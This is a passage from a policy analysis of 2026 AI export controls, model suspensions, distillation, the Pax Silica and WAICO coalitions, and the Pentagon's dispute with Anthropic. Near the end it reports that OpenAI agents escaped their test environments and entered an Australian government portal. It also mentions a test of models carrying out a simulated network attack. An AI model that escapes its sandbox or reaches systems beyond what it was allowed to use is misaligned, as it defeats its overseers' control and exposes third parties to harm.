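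How much the suspension protected anyone depends on what attackers could use instead, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. The Foreign Policy In Focus article cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in one attempt out of ten. Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier Anthropic model, had done so more often. Removing the stronger models probably limited attackers somewhat, but GPT-5.5 was still a capable substitute.

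Defenders also lost access to the models. By then, participants in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings behind the directive and called the government's response an "own goal". CEPA also concluded that the response had hurt cyber defenders. A suspension helps only if it hinders attackers more than defenders, and the government published no evidence that this one did.

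Chatham House adds that blocking models just before release does not slow their development. It also criticises the exclusion of foreign AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities), because allies need shared evidence to prepare for a crisis. Kerry wants Congress to replace "haphazard lurches" with a law on reviewing the most capable models. CEPA asks what level of capability should count as a security risk. The directive set no such threshold, so other developers could not tell whether their own models might also be restricted.

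These criticisms apply more strongly to the ban on foreigners than to a temporary suspension. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since criminals can be American and many defenders are foreign. A law that let officials suspend any model for a fixed period, on published grounds and with a right of appeal, would have dealt with the same danger without singling out allies. The lack of such a law helps explain why the administration used export controls, though the administration itself had chosen to make its June order voluntary.

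### Distillation

A rival that cannot obtain a model's weights can still distil the model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the replies. The rival's model gains some of the original's abilities without the rival breaking into the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this with its models.

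Access controls can make distillation harder. A developer can verify its customers' identities, limit their usage and close accounts that seem to be collecting training data. But many queries used for distillation look like ordinary use, and a banned laboratory can get answers through someone else's account. CEPA cites reports that China had gained access even to Mythos.

A developer that distills a stronger model still needs a fairly capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. The distilled model tends to be strongest on the kinds of questions the developer asked. Distillation cannot begin until the developer can use the stronger model, so a later release delays it. Keeping the stronger model entirely inside the company that made it would prevent distillation unless someone stole the weights or misused internal access, but it would also keep customers and allies from benefiting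 from the model.

Each country added to a scheme of trusted partners makes the coalition more useful to its members, but also adds users whose accounts a rival might exploit. The United States would need its partners to screen users and report suspicious activity to a common standard, much as CoCom's members needed one another to police exports. A partner that failed to do so would weaken the protection for everyone.

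### Open-weight releases

Distillation can narrow the gap between a rival's models and the best American ones. If the rival then publishes its models' weights, anyone can use the abilities it acquired. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models.

American export law does little to restrict such releases. A Chinese company that trains a model in China does not normally need the US government's permission to publish it, although it may need American chips to train it. BIS's regulations also exempt software that its makers have distributed widely. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have invoked this exemption for Fable 5, but the exemption fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can download the models themselves.

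Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The framework relies on American companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." The US government could keep Chinese models out of its own agencies or discourage American companies from using them, but neither step would stop someone in another country from downloading one.

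Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models match American ones after seven months on average, which gives a rough idea of how long model controls can work. If a Chinese developer then publishes the matching model's weights, restricting the American model will have kept its abilities from the public for about seven months. The period could be shorter if distillation speeds up the Chinese developer, or longer if the American company keeps its model private for a while before release.

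With seven months of early access, defenders can find and repair many software flaws before attackers have an equally good model, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Excluding allies wastes part of that time, because their hospitals, banks and power companies run much of the same software and have their own systems to check.

Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, no company can switch it off in response to a letter from the Commerce Department. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a government or company runs at once, but they offer much less protection against a criminal group that needs only one server.

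## Who belongs to each bloc: Pax Silica, China's organisation and the countries between

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it treated all foreigners alike, but its chip controls have usually favoured some countries over others. Since December 2025 it has also led Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains that governments can join. China has founded its own organisation. If shared values decided membership, Pax Silica would admit only democracies.

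### Three tiers of chip buyers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for licensing advanced chips. The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, whose companies could buy chips largely without licences. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and BIS expected to refuse their licence applications. All other countries were in the middle tier, where BIS limited the number of chips they could buy.

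Each middle-tier country was limited to 790 million in total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could raise its country's limit by signing a security agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could also build data centres that didn't count towards the limit if BIS approved them, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

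All 18 partners were democracies, so democracy may have been a condition for the top tier, but it was not enough, because Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle tier with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The European Commission objected that the rule restricted some EU members and not others. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes similar complaints from the UAE, India and Singapore, which disliked the idea that Washington had to keep them at least a generation behind.

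In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One of its reasons was that second-tier status would damage relations with dozens of countries.

### Chips for the Gulf and packages for everyone

Trump toured the Gulf that week. In Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies with data centres in the UAE. One year's imports would have been ten times what the Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-tier country over three years, and the newer chips are faster than H100s.

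Approval came more slowly and on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Washington expected Gulf buyers to meet conditions before it trusted them. By the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the UAE's G42 in 2024, the company had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its Chinese investments. These conditions concerned G42's links to China, and none required the UAE to hold elections.

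In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up what became the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software, and the government helps, for example with financing. The Atlantic Council notes that some companies asked to include trusted foreign suppliers in these groups, but that non-American firms appear ineligible. In February 2026 a White House official announced a scheme to integrate partner countries' companies into American AI, but the Commerce Department's guidance the following month did not mention it. Foreign governments can therefore join the programme as customers much more easily than their companies can join as suppliers.

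### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to

The State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding text, which appears in Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). They agreed to:

- work together on every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models;
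- reduce "excessive dependencies" on unreliable suppliers;
- respond to dumping and overcapacity;
- cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technologies;
- try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

The declaration does not mention democracy, human rights or China. The signatories base their partnership on "trust, technological complementarity, shared interests" and a commitment to prosperity. The nearest thing to a political principle is a reference to fair market practices. Export controls fit under the promise to cooperate on enforcement, but the declaration is not binding and each government sets its own policies.

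Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, explained how he chooses members at an event in January, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). He described a "coalition of capable partners" and said he was talking to other governments with unique capabilities. He denied that it was a China strategy, but he complained about an unnamed country that drives down commodity prices whenever a competitor appears. He wanted members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that Washington would not unexpectedly find that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. He also mentioned limits on dependence that would tighten over time, and preferential access to minerals.

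The Atlantic Council's account of each member's contribution fits this description. Japan and South Korea make chips and chip equipment, Australia has minerals, and Singapore is a hub for data and American technology companies. India has engineers, and Sweden makes 5G equipment. The UAE and Qatar have energy and substantial state capital. At least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

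Members describe Pax Silica in terms that suit them. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica" Summit* (2026) calls it cooperation among "like-minded countries". The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) refers to "trusted allies and partners" but justifies the EU's signature by citing supply chains, business opportunities and technological sovereignty. "Like-minded" fits Qatar only if it means agreeing about supply chains.

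### Who joined, and when

Published totals differ, mainly because writers counted at different times.

| Date | Signatories | New members |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 7 | The founders |
| January 2026 | 9 | Qatar, UAE |
| 6 May 2026 | 14 or 15 | India, Finland, Sweden, the Philippines, Norway |
| 25–26 June 2026 | 24 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama |
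| 31 July 2026 | 25 | Italy |

The number of members in May is uncertain. A US statement reposted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) calls Norway the fifteenth signatory. Tanner and colleagues count ten newcomers in June and 24 members afterwards, which implies only 14 before. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine newcomers, which would bring 15 members to the same total of 24. The sources therefore probably differ on when one member joined.

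Counts also differ because of Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement and did not sign the declaration. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories as of August, and the number was unchanged in late October.

The Netherlands was the most important newcomer, because of ASML. It had attended the first summit but declined to sign for months, despite repeated American requests. Its signature in June did not settle the dispute over ASML's sales. By November the Dutch government was publicly opposing the MATCH Act, and Congress gave the Netherlands no exemption for having joined.

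### The statement of 35 and the San Francisco Declaration

At the June summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a looser text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This is a shared value of a kind, but it concerns how much governments should regulate companies, not whether citizens can choose their governments, so a monarchy can sincerely sign the statement too.

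A smaller group went further in November. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the ten countries that had signed by 15 November: the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE. They adopted common definitions of the two things Helberg had wanted to define in January:

- Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile country a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage.
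- Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate supply chains.

The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both. They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The signatories have no duty to refuse any particular sale, but common definitions could still be useful, since two governments that classify the same tool differently will license it differently.

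Little money has followed so far. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million is less than 3% of the $9 billion in sales that the MATCH Act might cost ASML, so it could not compensate an ally for joining strict controls.

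The department also offered up to $50 million for a system in Panama that would compare cargo manifests with customs and shipping records to flag suspicious shipments. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce export controls on chips, and lists it among the initiative's few tangible results. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against plans for a Pax Silica industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields.

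Singapore's case shows that signing gives a country little protection from export controls. On 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as an "aligned partner", BIS announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries.

### Ten countries compared

The table shows each country's membership, how the November licence rule applies to it, and the result of a simple political test of whether voters have a realistic chance of replacing the national government.

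| Country | Can voters replace the government? | Pax Silica by November 2026 | Under the five-country licence rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Founder | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Joined June 2026 | No |
| India | Yes | Joined February 2026 | No |
| Singapore | Doubtful | Founder | Yes |
| UAE | No | Joined January 2026 | No |
| Qatar | No | Joined January 2026 | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Joined June 2026 | No |
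| Brazil | Yes | Outside | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Outside | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Guest in December 2025, then outside | No |

Hereditary rulers govern the UAE and Qatar. Kazakhstan holds elections, but its voters have never voted a president out. The same party has won every general election in Singapore since independence. A yes or no is crude, and the finer ratings from Freedom House and V-Dem would separate India from Japan. A country with a "no" in the last column may still face other licence requirements. Kazakhstan had to wait for an American licence for the chips in its first national supercomputer.

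Pax Silica does not require its members to be democracies, as the UAE's membership shows. The Diffusion Rule's top tier, set out in January 2025, contained only democracies, so the political threshold for favoured treatment has since fallen. Brazil's case shows that being a democracy does not protect a country from chip restrictions.

The table cannot show how much democracy improves a country's chances of membership, because its ten countries were chosen partly as awkward cases. All three of its clear non-democracies are members and all three outsiders are democracies, which might suggest that democracy hurts. The full list suggests the opposite, since only three of the 25 signatories at the end of July (the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan) were clearly undemocratic and two (Singapore and El Salvador) were doubtful. But rich countries with advanced industries tend to be democracies, so a government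 that picked members purely for their industries would also end up with mostly democratic partners.

Canada's absence is hard to explain on either view. It is a democracy with minerals, AI researchers and a place in the old top tier. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists it among the guests at the first summit, and Bean reports criticism of its absence since then. The membership list doesn't show whether Washington left Canada out or Canada preferred to stay out.

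### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with poorer countries. Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

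On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty that creates an intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. The signatories include Russia and Belarus, according to *Development under control*, an article from the Belarusian state outlet SB News. Unlike Pax Silica's declaration, a treaty can give an organisation a legal existence that survives a change of government in a member country. That legal existence does not guarantee that WAICO will restrict what anyone does with AI.

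Beijing's offer addresses a demand from governments. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue that month, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency published a plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems, along with examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries. China can share open-weight models at almost no cost, but sharing compute is harder because its own companies are short of advanced chips.

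Beijing still says that governments should not divide AI by ideology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain. It argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all of humanity.

Much of this line's appeal is that any kind of government can accept it. But it also amounts to a value, that states should leave one another's political systems alone. A member that accepts it has little ground to object if another uses AI to watch dissidents. Pax Silica's founding declaration gives members no ground to object either, so the two groups are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

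Pax Silica and China's organisation are both still small. Together they had signed up 52 countries by the end of July, including one that belonged to both, and the EU's signature covers about 20 more. Well over 100 countries belonged to neither.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the member that both blocs share. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and three weeks later the country signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at the Shanghai conference, ahead of the UN Secretary-General, and opened in Mandarin. He told the audience that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence."

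RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that the Kazakh government, with oil making up about half of the country's exports, hopes AI will become an export industry and improve the rest of the economy. The country relies heavily on American technology. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. The American developer Firebird plans a $10 billion data centre complex in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, which the AI minister says will have 100,000 chips. China supplies parts of several other layers of the country's AI stack.

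Kazakhstan also has something to sell, because it holds large reserves of minerals that advanced chips need, and Washington wants suppliers outside China's control.

In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. Kazakhstan's double membership had prompted the letter. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a demand that countries pick a side, although the letter did not name China. The draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription". Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first, and the department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

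If the United States demanded that countries choose between Pax Silica and China's organisation, each would keep the membership it valued more. Joining Pax Silica brings few benefits in itself, so the demand would work mainly on countries that also expect to lose American chips or investment if they refuse. Kazakhstan is one of them, but by demanding a choice the United States would risk losing access to Kazakh minerals.

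Neither side has publicly forced Kazakhstan to choose. In September, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Радио Free Europe's regional service Азаттык Азия, said Washington was reportedly asking Kazakhstan to decide. On 2 October, Firebird and Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement for a data centre, and the minister plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. RUSI reported on 22 October that Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed in San Francisco on 15 November, but neither were Germany and the Netherlands, so its absence does not prove that it was penalised.

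### Capable or like-minded

One argument for choosing capable partners is that a coalition seeking secure mineral supplies has to include countries with mines or refineries, many of which are not democracies. The Atlantic Council argues that leaving mineral producers out gives competitors an opening, and criticises Pax Silica for having too few of them. A second argument is that data centres need far more capital and electricity than most democracies can quickly supply, and the Gulf states have plenty of both.

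Supporters can add that exclusion would not make the Gulf states or Kazakhstan more democratic. Bean warns that countries without a good American offer may choose less secure AI. A government that depends on American chips also has to heed American conditions, as G42 did over Huawei. A test of capability is easier to apply honestly than a test of democracy, which Washington has often relaxed for useful allies, including the dictatorships in CoCom.

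Pax Silica's members have no common view of China, whereas CoCom's members feared the same enemy. Kazakhstan joined China's organisation within a month of joining Pax Silica, and Helberg denies that Pax Silica is aimed at Beijing. A partner that joins for chips and investment has good reason to keep its other options open, and it will sell to China if that pays better.

Shared values might reduce this problem, because a government that joined only for commercial reasons will reconsider its membership whenever prices change, but the dispute over ASML shows that they would not remove it. The Atlantic Council argues that members must see value in the initiative beyond the next three years, and America's sudden licence requirement for Singapore will have made that harder.

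Many supporters of democratic leadership in AI fear what authoritarian governments would do with the technology, which raises a deeper objection. Supplying tens of thousands of the best chips to companies backed by Gulf monarchies keeps the chips out of Chinese hands, but it gives a similar capability to other rulers whom voters cannot remove. Amodei's coalition would admit such governments only if they agreed to reject AI-powered repression. Neither Pax Silica nor the San Francisco Declaration has such a requirement.

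Washington could add surveillance conditions to chip licences without expelling any country. The licences for G42 and Humain already depend on conditions about security and reporting. To enforce the new conditions, officials would need inspectors who could see how customers use the chips, and they would have to be willing to stop deliveries to a government that is also an investor.

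## What a coalition of democracies leaves ungoverned

Export controls determine who can get a technology, but have little effect on what people who already have it do with it. In AI, many of those people work for American companies and agencies. The US government can attach conditions when it licenses chip exports to Gulf companies, but no other government can impose such conditions on the United States, which needs no licence to use American chips at home.

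Governing the use of a technology requires a rule, a way to detect violations, and a penalty. Allied export controls on chips and chipmaking tools provide all three for sales to China, but none for the allies' own armies, police and laboratories, or for a disease or cyberattack that starts inside the coalition and spreads.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets without human involvement. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic could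 not enforce them through the software or directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

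On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

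Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so it sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company it treated as a saboteur, telling it "we are very close here". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

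Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

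The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so no ruling will settle whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own vendors, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns.

The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. This is a good reason to set the limits through legislation instead of a contract, but a weaker reason to have no limits beyond present law, because present law allows the data purchases that worried Amodei. If Congress had banned the mass analysis of such data, "all lawful uses" would have excluded it, and the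 two sides would have had much less to disagree about.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Trump applied the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Tanner and colleagues interpret this as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

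Any army would want assurance that a supplier could not switch off its software during an operation. The memorandum also requires testing and makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. But it prohibits only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so it does not restrict the legal purchase of personal data. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service.

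Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject and the guidance issued under it. The guidance listed forbidden uses of AI, including tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights and removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Constitution and other laws still restrict some of these uses, but agencies no longer have that list to follow.

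The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and use, but does not ban them. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials had deadlines for organising it. Congress has shown some interest in setting its own limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July, but committee approval does not make the rules law.

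### An earlier test with spyware

Democracies have faced a similar problem with commercial spyware, which secretly takes over a phone and lets the operator read messages or turn on the microphone. Police can use the same program to investigate a murder that a government uses against a journalist. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a market of 435 connected entities in 42 countries, and some of the best-known sellers come from democracies.

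Governments already license spyware exports. A licensing officer who mainly asks whether the buyer is a friendly government will approve a sale to a European democracy, but this check does not prevent abuse after the sale. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, describes the cases of journalists, activists and political opponents in five European countries. One of them, the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis, needed almost five years to get a ruling that Predator spyware had been used on him. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator. The European Parliament had called in 2023 for stronger safeguards and a fund for victims' legal costs, but Rijtano found its recommendations unimplemented three years later.

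Progress has been slow partly because governments both regulate the trade in commercial hacking tools and buy the products. Lawfare, an American journal of national security law, argues that these conflicting roles make restrictions hard to agree on. In 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process to deal with irresponsible use of the tools. According to ARTICLE 19's *Letter to EU Institutions on the Paragon Case* (2025), 25 countries adopted its non-binding code for states. In November 2026 the United States joined Britain and France in backing voluntary guidelines for the industry. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that human rights groups said these fell short.

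Israel and India, where important spyware companies are based, do not take part in the Pall Mall Process, and neither does Spain, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*. Israel and India both belong to Pax Silica. Authoritarian customers have plenty of access to spyware. Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* counts 48 governments that pursue dissidents and refugees abroad, and finds that at least 19 of them use commercial spyware. Amirfar's *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (2026) calls on governments to work towards binding, enforceable rules.

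Export law can sometimes punish misconduct. In November 2021 BIS put the Israeli company NSO Group on the Entity List because foreign governments had used its Pegasus spyware against journalists, activists and officials. The United States did this even though Israel is a close ally, which gave other sellers reason to fear being listed too. But the listing penalised only the seller, not the governments that had misused Pegasus.

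### Which rules bind the members

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI but is not legally binding. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, and some of them are not democracies. The endorsing governments promise to use military AI in line with international law, to test it, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons, set up inspections or cover domestic surveillance.

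The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The Biden administration signed it, but signing alone does not make a country a party. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A government that wanted to use AI to watch its critics would probably describe the work as national security.

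| Rule | Legal force | Military use | Surveillance for national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 political declaration | None | General promises | Domestic surveillance not covered |
| Council of Europe convention | Binds countries that ratify it | Excluded | A country may exempt it |
| EU AI Act | Binds EU members | Excluded | Excluded |
| June 2026 US memorandum | Binds US agencies | Must be lawful | Must be lawful and authorised |

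Older law still applies to all of this. Armies that use AI must obey the laws of war, and Europeans can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights over secret surveillance. In 2021 that court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the ruling came eight years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and the court has no authority over the United States.

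These exemptions weaken the case for a values-based alliance. Its supporters want democracies to lead because they expect democracies to use AI with more restraint, but democracies have agreed on hardly any specific limits on military and intelligence uses of AI. Courts and elections still protect a democracy's own citizens, though slowly, and they do little for foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, for example.

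### Harm that starts inside the coalition

Export controls can make it harder for a hostile government to build AI weapons or run large hacking campaigns. They have much less effect on dangers that don't require a hostile government. Someone trying to engineer a pathogen would need a capable model, biological materials and considerable laboratory skill, and could find all of them in a coalition country. A criminal group can attack a hospital abroad with a model it rents or downloads.

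Companies can also lose control of AI systems that they build legally. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American company, escaped their test environments and got into an Australian government portal. A complete ban on chip sales to China would not have stopped them.

A rough calculation suggests that denying China computing power would leave most of the risk of losing control of an AI in place. It assumes that this risk rises in proportion to the computing power behind the AI. On the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the power in the largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and other countries have the remaining 10%. Taking away all of China's share would therefore remove 15% of the risk. If Chinese developers took three times as much risk with each unit of compute, they would account for 45 parts out of 130, or about 35%, and removing their share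 would still leave nearly two-thirds of the risk.

The assumption that the danger depends on total compute is crude, since the most capable models probably matter more. But American companies also build most of those models. Slower Chinese progress might still reduce the risk indirectly if American companies used the extra time for safety.

### Ryan's objection to a closed coalition

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, argues more broadly that if the risks are global, a closed group of states cannot manage them. He agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, and credits him with going further than the industry had before. But he objects to the international half of Amodei's plan, a coalition that starts with democracies and treats universal membership as a distant hope.

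He thinks such a group would lack two things that any system for managing risk needs:

- Verification, because inspectors have to see the places where the risks are, including countries the coalition does not trust.
- Legitimacy, because governments are more likely to follow rules that they helped to write.

Ryan adds that many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks, since their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer systems have weak defences. In his essay, Amodei mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan also argues that democracies weaken their own claim to write the rules if they shut out most of the people who would have to live with them. He wants the UN General Assembly to start talks on verification before AI's next big advance. Eventually, a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify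 the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The verification argument is weaker than Ryan suggests, at least for now. Because so much of the compute is in the United States, a coalition that inspected only its own members would see most frontier development. But neither Pax Silica nor the San Francisco Declaration lets one member inspect another's laboratories. Until that changes, the coalition will have trouble verifying what its own members do, as well as what China does.

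How much legitimacy matters depends on who has to cooperate. A few suppliers can keep chipmaking tools from China whatever the rest of the world thinks of the policy. But screening orders for dangerous DNA requires cooperation from companies in every country, because one careless company can sell what the others refuse to. Developers everywhere would also have to agree to hold back the weights of a dangerous model, since one Chinese release would make it available to anyone. In these cases the coalition needs outsiders to follow its rules, and it can offer them little reason to do so if it treats them mainly as a threat.

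### The case for starting small

Defenders of a core group can reply that a dozen governments with similar laws could agree on a testing standard in a year, find out what works and improve it. The group could then use access to chips and models to attract other countries, as Amodei intends. Ryan's description of the coalition as closed therefore fits how it would start better than what it aims to become.

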